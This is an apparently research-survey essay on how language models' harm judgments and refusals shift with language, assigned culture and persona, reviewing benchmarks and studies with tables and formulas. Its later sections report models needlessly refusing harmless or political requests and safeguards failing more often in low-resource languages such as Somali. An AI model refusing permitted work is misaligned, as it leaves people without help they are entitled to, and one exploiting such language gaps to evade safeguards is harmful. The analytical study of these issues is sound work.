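The cultural theory of risk can explain these differences neatly. On this account, a hierarchical institution such as a Chinese state committee lists threats to order. Companies in a competitive market list fraud, theft of property and breaches of privacy, as individualists would. University researchers, who are assumed to lean egalitarian, add inequality and the concentration of power, both of which appear in the MIT repository.

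This explanation has the same weakness as Adams's account of the seat-belt debate, because it infers the authors' outlook from the list it is meant to explain. Nobody has given the people who wrote these lists a worldview questionnaire. The simpler explanations also allow more exact predictions. Chinese law had banned subversion, ethnic hatred and pornography online since 2000, so anyone who knew that law could have predicted much of TC260's wording. Knowing only that the authors were hierarchists, one could have predicted that they would care about order, but not that they would include damage to the national image and leave out disobedience to parents.

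Mary Douglas's idea that institutions overlook the dangers they cause fits the taxonomies better. In AILuminate, the harm always starts with a "malicious or vulnerable" user, and the test is whether the product assists. It leaves out job losses, energy use and the market power of AI companies, all of which the MIT researchers, who don't sell chatbots, include. But a company's lawyers and shareholders would also prefer to leave these harms out, and a test of single answers could not measure them. Douglas's theory, commercial interest and the limits of the method all predict the same omissions, so the omissions don't show which explanation is right.

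MLCommons' two benchmarks come closer to a test. AILuminate has no category for taboo, while Pluralis, published the following year, has a separate scale for custom. Several people worked on both, including Alicia Parrish, who was one of the main authors of the first and led the second. Their ways of life probably didn't change in a year, but the benchmark's purpose did, and MLCommons added partners such as Seoul National University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which it asked to define acceptable behaviour for their own cultures. Culture entered the second list through the people who wrote the prompts, but only after MLCommons had decided to ask them.

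## How a model's harm judgments change with language and assigned culture

MLCommons recruited people in six places to write and rate prompts for Pluralis. This kind of recruitment takes time and money, and it is cheaper to ask a language model what is harmful, either in the local language or with an instruction to answer as a local person would. This is useful only if the language or the instruction moves the model's answers closer to what people in that place think.

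*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) shows that a model's moral verdict can reverse between languages. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. The example doesn't show which verdict Chinese readers would give.

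### Where a model's standard of harm comes from

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, in which people complain, accuse, apologise and argue about right and wrong. Developers then adjust what it treats as harmful, using human ratings and written rules such as a harm taxonomy. Each source can favour some societies over others, because most of the text is in English, the raters may come from only a few countries, and the rules depend on who has power over the developer. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, note that the Chinese government requires the country's models to embed socialist values, while the leaders of American companies decide for themselves what counts as harm.

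A model might judge the same act differently in Hindi and in English for several reasons. The language may act as a cue to local norms. Someone who writes in Hindi probably lives in India, so an answer that assumes Indian laws and manners may serve them better. The model may draw on different training text in each language, or the translation may have changed the scenario. An "informal payment" to an official could become a gift in one language and a bribe in another, and people would judge those differently too.

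Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that matched the model's answers to moral dilemmas. About 97 per cent of the web pages matching English answers were in English, and 89 per cent of those matching Chinese answers were in Chinese. Only about 3 per cent of the text in the English answers copied the training data word for word, so the model was not simply reciting stored verdicts. A matching phrase doesn't show that a page caused a verdict.

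A model with little training text in a language may simply understand it badly. Its mistakes in Hindi could then look like Indian values.

### What a sound test needs

To separate these explanations, researchers need to give the same model the same item and change only the language. They should also repeat the question and reword it within one language, to measure how much the answers vary when the language doesn't change. Bilingual people should check the translations, and native speakers of each language should judge the same items in it. Without those judgments, researchers can't tell whether a change in the model's verdict brings it closer to local opinion or further from it.

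Few studies meet all of these conditions. Most also ask models whether an act is wrong or acceptable, not whether it is harmful. Since people can condemn an act without reporting any harm, such studies are only indirect evidence about harm judgments.

### One story, two languages

Switching languages usually changes both the language of the story a model reads and the language it reasons in before its verdict. Li and colleagues varied the two separately, using 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged the stories in all four combinations, with the story and the reasoning each in English or Chinese. The table shows how many percentage points the share of story authors judged to be at fault moved on average.

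| Source of the stories | Story's language changed | Reasoning's language changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Chinese collection | 3.3 | 6.9 |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. Changing the language of the reasoning moved the results of Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, by more than 20 points. Claude's results moved by less than 3 points when either the language or the assigned culture changed.

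Translation probably doesn't explain the larger effect, that of the reasoning language, because the model reads the same story whichever language it reasons in. This effect was also about twice the size of the effect of the story's language when the team used Google Translate instead of its original translations. But the instruction to reason in Chinese also assigned the model the role of a native Chinese speaker, so some of the effect may come from that role. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

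Li and colleagues ran each condition only once. If 15 per cent of the 847 Reddit verdicts flipped at random, with either direction equally likely, most flips would cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of about one point. The averages in the table are well above that, but a two-point shift in a single model may mean very little.

Using Chinese did not bring the models closer to Chinese opinion. On the stories from the Chinese collection, the models found the author at fault about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Chinese annotators. The size of this gap is uncertain because the team had to convert the annotators' multiple-choice answers into verdicts. Most models became even more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. The relative influence of concerns such as care and loyalty on the verdicts stayed much the same across languages, with an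 average rank correlation of 0.88, so the models seem to have become less strict in Chinese without changing their moral priorities.

### Agreement with local people

For part of their study, Farid and colleagues had a better human comparison in UniMoral, a set of moral dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had labelled independently. The table shows how well 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, matched the majority answer in each language, measured by F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives an answer wrongly or misses cases where that answer was right.

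| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Models match Hindi speakers in Hindi far less well than they match English speakers in English. The two would be about equal if the language of a prompt worked well as a cue to local norms. When people choose each of two answers equally often, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 0.33, so the models' Hindi score looks more like failure at the task than like Indian values. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), an earlier study of UniMoral, also found that models were less confident in Arabic and Hindi. Hindi speakers may have disagreed more among themselves, which would make their majority answer harder to predict, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

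Farid and colleagues also tested the models on a separate set of dilemmas labeled by Chinese annotators. The models agreed with those annotators most when the dilemmas were in Russian, which is even harder to explain by local norms.

Haslett and colleagues tested whether a model's country of origin matters. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the newer moral foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model answered 20 times in each condition. They then compared the models' answers with those of about 500 people from each country for the questionnaire and more than 2,300 from each for the survey. On their measure of similarity, 1 means an identical pattern of answers and 0 means no relation.

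All the models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the survey questions, the average difference in similarity was 0.30, and it was only about 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking in a group's language raised similarity to that group by about 0.04, and so did telling the model that it was a member of that group.

The questionnaire results need more careful interpretation because even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. The Chinese participants may have varied more among themselves, which would make their individual answers harder for any model to match. But the models' answers leaned towards the Americans' considerably more than the Chinese averages did.

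*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that models' moral answers vary by language and interpreted this more hopefully, as a sign that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms. But answers can vary in the wrong direction. Haslett and colleagues point out that the models in that study gave purity more weight in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. People in Western countries, however, have the lowest purity scores.

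Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a more specific explanation, that languages carry traces of their speakers' experience with corrupt or reliable institutions. If so, a model should be more tolerant of a bribe in Bengali than in Danish. Six models rated the acceptability of various acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages. In the first study, which explicitly named the institutions, the 48,128 ratings did not support the idea. In the second, ratings varied more between languages for scenarios that left the state of the institutions unclear than for private dilemmas, such as whether to deceive a friend.

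The support from the second study is weak. The main planned comparison, between unclear and openly described institutions, was not statistically significant. Ratings also differed little between languages, with a standard deviation of at most 0.34 points for any unclear scenario. These differences matched differences in the quality of institutions only after Powdthavee removed Chinese from the analysis, a step chosen after seeing the data. Even a strong match would not show agreement with local people, because Powdthavee compared the ratings with indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, not with local people's judgments. For example, Bangladeshis who have to pay bribes may well object to them more strongly than Danes who have never seen one.

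One result suggests that written rules or censorship can look like a cultural difference. In Mandarin, the Chinese model DeepSeek rated acts involving institutions as less acceptable than Western models did, but not private dilemmas. Powdthavee attributes this to political content moderation, which seems more likely than a Chinese intolerance of bribery because the pattern appears in only one company's model.

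### Questions about harm itself

Models judge some harms more consistently across languages than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether the same chatbot answers were safe in English and in French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi translations. The table shows how consistent each model was across the six languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

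| Judge | Violence and other overt harms | Regulated advice and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | Same verdict every time |
| Command A | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The low scores for advice partly reflect how the measure works. Command A's verdicts on advice matched across languages almost 99 per cent of the time, but a judge that calls nearly everything safe will match itself that often by chance. The few answers it called unsafe in one language, it usually called safe in another. Those few matter most to a developer who uses such a judge to find bad financial advice.

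No people rated these answers, so a judge could be consistent and still wrong. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with people. In that study, 23 models and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated how harmful more than 1,500 associations were, such as linking women with administrative jobs. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about religion, age, immigration status, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues note that fairness research has concentrated on gender, so the models may have picked up that field's priorities. Because all the human raters lived in one country, the study can't show whether the models agree less with people elsewhere.

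*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) provides the best evidence on how models compare with native speakers in several languages. It tested whether five open moderation systems could tell hateful messages from harmless ones that look similar. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, but "queer" can also be an insult. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed near chance in Hindi written in Latin letters and in Arabic, which means their Arabic judgments didn't follow an Arab standard of harm or any other.

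### Trolley problems in more than 100 languages

Researchers ran some of the first large experiments of this kind in 2024, using the Moral Machine, an online study in which people had decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used it to look for bias in models across languages. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put 460 dilemmas to 19 models in each of 107 languages. They compared the results with about 40 million human answers on six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or more lives over fewer:

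misalignment = √(sum of (human share − model share)² over the six preferences)

The score runs from 0 to about 2.45, and lower scores are closer to human preferences. Only three models scored below 0.6, a score that corresponds to a typical difference of about 24 percentage points per preference. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Most models were no closer to human preferences in widely spoken languages than in others.

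The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the English advantage that Farid and colleagues found. If 80 per cent of people would spare the larger group and a model always does, the model would be right every time under Farid and colleagues' method, because it matches the majority, but 20 points away from people under Jin and colleagues' method. The number of people who speak a language is also a poor guide to how much training text it has. The human answers were grouped by country, so Jin and colleagues had to match countries to languages, and they used Spanish for both Spain and Mexico.

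Jin and colleagues tested whether rewording a dilemma within the same language changes a model's answer. They gave two Llama models five versions of each dilemma in 14 languages. In about 24 per cent of cases, fewer than four of the five versions produced the same answer. Studies that count changed verdicts between languages should first subtract this kind of instability, but few do.

### People in a foreign language

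People's answers to trolley problems can also depend on the language they are written in. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that people were substantially more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, and argued that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to killing.

Later studies found a narrower effect and cast doubt on this explanation. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the effect when the act was pushing a man off a footbridge, but not when it was diverting a trolley. Emotions were weaker in both cases, so weaker emotion could not explain the difference. They suggested that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. A meta-analysis described in *Beyond Trolleyology* likewise found an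 effect only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, tested Russian speakers in English and found that proficiency and comprehension matter, so some of the apparent moral shift may be misunderstanding.

The effect is real in some dilemmas but probably too small to matter much for content ratings. It matters here mainly because the same person can answer differently in two languages without changing culture, so a difference between a model's answers in two languages doesn't prove a cultural difference either. Li and colleagues compare their results with the human effect but call the analogy imperfect, since a language model is not a bilingual speaker.

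### Models with a regional persona

A developer can also keep the prompt in English and tell the model whose view to take. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps a model notice harms that outsiders miss. They wrote 10,709 prompts for image generators, each describing an everyday scene with a hidden offensive meaning in one of six regions. A scene might include a number that the European far right uses as a code. Another 2,648 prompts described harms that people anywhere would recognise.

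One model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every prompt for harm from 0 to 10, once with no persona and once as each of six fictional anthropologists, with notes on the region's history and society. On the culture-specific prompts, the average score was 7.74 with the persona for the relevant region and 6.92 without a persona. On the general harms, the two averages differed by only 0.02. Each persona also scored its own region's prompts higher than the other personas did, so the personas were not simply stricter about everything.

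It is less clear that there is no gap on general harms when other models are the judge. The table shows how much a persona raised the average score on the East Asian part of the test.

| Judge | Culture-specific harms | General harms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.18 |

With GPT-5.4, half of the increase also appeared on harms that need no local knowledge. The persona instructions were to look for hidden meanings, which could make the model more suspicious in general.

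Jang and colleagues addressed this objection by giving the East Asian persona different notes. Its average score was 7.67 with notes on East Asia, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with notes on Europe. The content of the notes clearly matters, but the notes on East Asia raised the score by only 0.22 points compared with no notes. The rest of the gap must come from the persona itself, either because it brings out knowledge the model already had or because it makes the model more likely to label content offensive.

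Personas can also lower harm scores. On an older safety test, a judge with no persona gave health advice an average harm score of 6.8, while the North American and South Asian personas both gave it 3.2. Access to doctors and attitudes to medicine differ greatly between those regions, so the identical scores suggest that having a persona mattered more than which one.

### Why persona scores are not local opinion

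The gap of 0.82 is between two sets of scores from one model under different instructions, so it measures how the model responds to a persona, not how people in the region would respond to the prompts. The researchers chose what went into each persona's notes, and the model supplied the rest from training text that includes outsiders' ideas about the region. Even if the model imitated an anthropologist perfectly, its scores would be a poor guide to what a shopkeeper or a teenager finds offensive.

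The model's scores alone can't show whether the judge was closer to local opinion with or without a persona. If representative samples of people in the six regions had rated the same prompts at 6.5 on average, the judge without a persona, at 6.92, would have been closer than the personas, at 7.74, despite its supposed blind spot. If the people's average had been 8, the personas would have been closer.

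Jang and colleagues had at least one native speaker from the relevant region confirm that each culture-specific prompt was harmful there. This is good evidence that the hidden meanings exist, but one person's confirmation doesn't show how many others would agree or how serious they would consider the harm. The team also removed symbols with disputed meanings, for which local opinion would be most informative.

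The benchmark also doesn't include harmless scenes that resemble the harmful ones, so a persona that saw a far-right code in every number on a football shirt would do very well on it. Adding shirts with harmless numbers would show whether the persona can tell coded numbers from ordinary ones.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, used as judges, agreed on whether an answer was harmful for 93 per cent of 2,896 answers. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because two models from the same company could share the same mistakes about Igbo speakers.

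### Predicting what groups of people would say

Saakyan and colleagues asked models to predict whether a majority of raters in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe, then compared the predictions with people's ratings of 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on part of the data, and prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as raters from each quadrant.

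A useful model has to beat the trivial strategy of answering "unsafe" every time. If a share p of the items really is unsafe, that strategy has an F1 score of:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In D3, a majority in quadrant III (traditional and survival) would probably object to about 60 per cent of the comments, so always answering "unsafe" for that quadrant would score 0.75. The models beat this strategy on CREHate and DICES-990, but not consistently on D3, the only dataset with ratings from all four quadrants. In quadrants II and IV, every model did about as well as this strategy or worse.

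Some of the models' errors may come from the ratings themselves, because some quadrant verdicts rest on three to five raters and no model can predict the part of a verdict that is due to chance. All four models were also small by current standards, so the largest models of late 2026 may perform differently. Even so, the result shows that developers shouldn't assume a model can stand in for a group of raters without testing it against them.

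Models did somewhat better at the more modest task of finding comments that people from different quadrants would dispute. Saakyan and colleagues trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to separate the 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3 from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, while labelling every comment as sensitive would score 0.67. Only Gemma's improvement over that baseline was statistically significant.

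Even a small improvement could save money. Suppose Gemma flagged 80 per cent of the sensitive comments. With a score of 0.72, it would also flag about 42 per cent of the safe ones. In a batch of 1,000 comments with 110 sensitive ones, roughly the proportion in D3, it would flag about 460 comments, including 88 of the sensitive ones, assuming it flagged the other 890 at the same rate as the safe comments in the test. Picking 460 comments at random would find about 51 sensitive ones. A developer who could afford diverse human raters for only half of the batch would therefore do better to use the model to select that half. But the developer would first need ratings from people in several quadrants to train the model, and more ratings for each new kind of content.

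## Why refusals differ between languages

A model can label a request harmful when asked and still comply with it, so its stated judgments predict its refusals poorly. Refusals also vary between languages, but researchers have found little evidence that this variation matches what speakers of those languages consider harmful.

In 2023 and 2024, several research teams reported that models refused harmful requests less often in low-resource languages, which have little training text, than in English. These languages included Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Some small open models still show this pattern. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reported that two models from 2024 refused all 100 harmful prompts in English, but in Somali Llama-3.1-8B refused only 7 and Gemma-2-9B refused 60. The difference can be much smaller in other cases. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*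 (2026), which relied on human graders, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English.

### Why a failure rate doesn't show the cause

Safety tests usually report a failure rate:

failure rate = unsafe answers ÷ all answers

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5 of 100 harmful prompts in English and to 15 of the same prompts in Thai. The developer may have done little safety training in Thai. A translator may have changed the meaning of some prompts. Some prompts may have an innocent reading that comes more naturally in Thai. Or the Thai text the model learned from may treat some of the acts as less serious. Any of these could produce the 15 per cent failure rate, but only the last involves a different idea of harm.

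One way to tell these explanations apart is to examine a model's internal activity. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful prompts fell from 88 per cent in high-resource languages to 44 per cent in low-resource ones, on average across several model families. Yet the models' internal activity separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well in most of the 23 languages. This suggests that training to refuse had not carried over fully to the low-resource languages. If the models had learned a different idea of harm from each language, the same prompts should have been harder to separate.

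### Splitting a failure into parts

Outsiders can't inspect most commercial models in this way. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separated the causes statistically instead. The study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 prompts, each in 10 languages. Some models ran at several settings for how much their answers vary, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers as safe or unsafe.

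The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to find questions that are unusually hard for one group of pupils compared with equally able pupils in another group. Here the models are the pupils, and a safe answer counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is zero, and more than 0.5 when the model's ability exceeds the prompt's difficulty. The table defines the other terms and gives invented values for one model and one prompt in two languages.

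| Term | Meaning | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| δ | How much safer this model is in this language than in English | 0 | −0.3 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict | 0 | 1.0 |
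| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 | 1 |

In English, the sum inside the brackets is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the chance of a safe answer is about 82 per cent. In the second language it is:

(2.0 − 0.3) − (0.5 + 0.2 + 1.0) = 0

The chance of a safe answer is then 50 per cent. If τ were zero, the sum would be 1.0 and the chance 73 per cent. About 9 points of the 32-point fall therefore come from the model and the language in general, and about 23 from something specific to this prompt in this language.

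Zhang and colleagues call τ the cross-lingual safety gap. It is what remains after other factors are accounted for, so mistranslations, unfamiliar references, grading errors and different ideas of harm can all contribute to it.

The remainder also depends on an assumption. Adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in a language would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine either value. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that most gaps are close to zero, and use as anchors 40 prompts whose results varied relatively little between languages. This seems reasonable, but it limits what can be learned about culture from the gap. If Bengali training text made a model more lenient about every kind of harm in Bengali, the leniency would show up in γ or δ, not τ.

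The gaps seem to be more than noise. Including them improved predictions of held-out answers, and separate halves of the data produced similar estimates. It is less certain which gaps are largest. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with another reference language, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average.

### Models that failed most often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. This is evidence against scarce training text being the main cause of unsafe answers, since models should then generally do worst in low-resource languages. OpenAI's models often did, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

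Grok's models gave unsafe answers to far more of the English prompts (22.0 per cent) than the Bengali ones (12.3 per cent). In versions that do not reason before answering, the figures were 35.4 and 18.8 per cent. DeepSeek's configurations failed on only about 3 per cent of prompts overall, so their doing worst in English may mean very little. The 22 configurations cover only 16 models. With one configuration per model, six of the 16 did worst in English.

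A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it misunderstood the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok in three low-resource languages. Only about 2 per cent of the answers showed incomprehension, and removing them barely changed the results.

Translation may also explain the difference, because people wrote the prompts in English and translating them may have weakened them. Yet every company's models received the same translations, and only some did worst in English. On a second set of prompts, a similar number of configurations, 22 of 53, also failed most often in English, this time including eight from OpenAI. The differences between companies suggest that developers' training choices matter a good deal, perhaps including how they balance helpfulness against caution. Zhang and colleagues have not identified the mechanism.

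The pattern is hard to explain by culture. Bengali speakers' ideas of harm might make models stricter or more lenient in Bengali, but the effect should go in the same direction for Grok and a competitor.

### What translation explains

Better translations went with slightly smaller gaps. The correlation was about −0.10, and squaring it gives the share of variance explained:

(−0.10)² = 0.01, or 1 per cent

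Automatic tools produced most of these quality scores, and their scores agreed only weakly with human ratings. But the link was even weaker when native speakers rated all 945 Bengali, Chinese and Thai translations.

Translation errors can still ruin individual results. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Zhang and colleagues identified six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps in those three languages, where chance would have put only about two badly translated prompts. But bad translations affect only 4 per cent of prompts, so they can't explain much of the variation across all of them. The correlation also uses ranks, so a very large gap counts for little more than a large one.

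In one case, translation into Bengali turned a request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up. Only 43 per cent of the answers counted as safe. The grading scale may have contributed to this low figure, because it gave its top scores to refusals and had no category for a helpful answer to an innocent question. A model that sensibly answered the question could therefore have been marked unsafe.

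The car prompt also weakens the evidence for a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps are concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons, more than in abstract ones such as discrimination. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest gaps, with an average of 4.0, but at least eight of the 18 are versions of the car prompt in different languages. Without those eight, the average would fall to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination (2.2). The average for weapons would still be higher, at 2.7.

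### Cultural mismatches in 12 of 30 prompts

Since translation explained so little overall, Zhang and colleagues looked for cultural causes. They took 30 translations that native speakers had rated as perfect but still had some of the most extreme gaps. The native speakers found at least one cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some prompts mentioned American institutions or public figures that mean little in Thailand or Bangladesh. In five of the 12, the speaker thought the prompt came across differently in their culture, for example as less threatening or more formal.

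The 12 cases make culture a plausible contributor to some extreme gaps, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but they don't measure how much it contributes. The researchers chose a small sample of prompts with extreme results and had no comparison group. All the prompts began in English, so perhaps 12 of any 30 would contain something foreign to a Thai reader, in which case the mismatches would not explain the gaps. To find out, the same speakers would have to judge well-translated prompts with small gaps too, preferably without knowing which prompts had large gaps.

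Being unfamiliar with a prompt's subject is also different from disagreeing about harm. A Thai speaker who has never heard of an American financier may still think it wrong to help a stranger find the financier's home address. The five prompts that came across differently are closer to showing a cultural difference in judging harm, but even with those, the speaker may have doubted the writer's intentions without approving of the act.

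The design could reveal only some cultural differences. Prompts from an English-language set can reveal where American ideas fail to carry over into Bengali, but only prompts written by local people could reveal a Bengali idea of harm that Americans lack. GPT-5.2 also graded every answer against the same written policy, so it would fail an answer that followed a more permissive local standard.

The grading looks fairly sound. Two of the researchers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 and 97 per cent, respectively, of a sample of 300 answers, though they relied on Google Translate for several languages. Three model judges disagreed on 18 per cent of the 100 most extreme gaps and 10 per cent of the rest, so grading errors may account for a few of those extreme gaps.

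Another result is evidence against a cultural explanation. If ideas of harm differed between languages, models should be stricter about some kinds of harm in one language and about other kinds in another. But language and harm category together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in the gaps between languages, and differences between individual prompts accounted for the rest. This evidence is weaker if the calculation considered language and category separately, because it would then miss cases where models were lenient about only one kind of harm in a particular language.

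### Needless refusals

A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero on harmful prompts, so tests also need harmless ones. According to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a single combined safety score would have made a model that refuses too little look much like one that refuses too much.

Needless refusals do not simply rise or fall with the amount of training text. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and several African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. Incoherent or off-topic answers, however, were more common in the African languages. That looks like a problem of competence, but like a needless refusal, it leaves a user with a reasonable question without help.

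GPT-5.2's refusals differed much more sharply between languages. It refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). More than 60 per cent of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The researchers suggest that certain English words trigger refusals, whatever the prompt means. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language, so the difference between languages also depends on the developer.

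Medical questions show a small difference in the opposite direction. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2 per cent of medical questions in Zulu, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and none in English or German. That is about 14 refusals in 800 Zulu and Swahili answers, too few to support a theory about culture. Newer OpenAI models almost never refused.

For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and politics in South Asia, including 125 harmless ones, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages of the region. Ten models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8 per cent of the time.

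Requiring 12 labels to match is a very strict test. If each version independently had an 84.3 per cent chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match about as rarely:

0.843¹² ≈ 0.13

Much of that could come from random variation in the answers and from mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, whose agreement with human graders was only 0.64 out of 1 after allowing for chance. Culture is unlikely to explain at least one of the differences. Answers to a question about caste superiority counted as unsafe in Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi, although speakers of all four languages live with caste.

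*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that sentence length did not explain why models wrongly refused some Spanish and Chinese texts, and suggested that meaning or culture was more likely to be the cause. But ruling out length leaves many other explanations, including individual words that a safety filter has learned to avoid.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether the same languages draw more refusals across models. It tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. No request involved harmful or illegal means. The comparison covered eight languages and excluded two models whose Swahili was unusable. Most models refused noticeably more in some languages than in others, but the order of the languages differed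 from model to model, with average correlations between −0.01 and 0.13. Averaged across models, refusal rates in the eight languages were within 5 percentage points of each other for each type of request.

Differences in refusal rates between languages seem to come from how each developer built its model. If models learned speakers' ideas of harm from each language, different models should refuse more in the same languages, but they mostly don't. The differences are not just noise, however, because within a single model, the languages ranked by refusal rate in a fairly similar order for different types of request.

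### Political subjects

Political refusals follow a clearer pattern, but they often depend more on the subject and the developer than on the language. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models, most of them from 2023, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, while the American models refused less than 3 per cent. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on the 30 least sensitive topics, so general caution can't explain their refusals.

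Models differ in which language they refuse most often. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Claude and GPT refused most in Chinese, while DeepSeek, Qwen and the model from the French company Mistral refused most in Arabic. Some answers counted as refusals only because the model said it didn't know the person, which may reflect a lack of training text.

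Changing the subject of a request can produce similar differences even when the language stays the same. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models with English-only requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five places that punish such criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14 per cent about five that do not, including Japan and Chile. Researchers who compared Thai prompts about Thailand's king with English prompts about Britain's could easily mistake this effect for one of language.

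*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the place names and the word for the government in otherwise identical requests, to isolate the effect of the subject. All the requests concerned lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. The table shows the percentage of requests that models refused in English.

| Developer's country | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
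|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| United States | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

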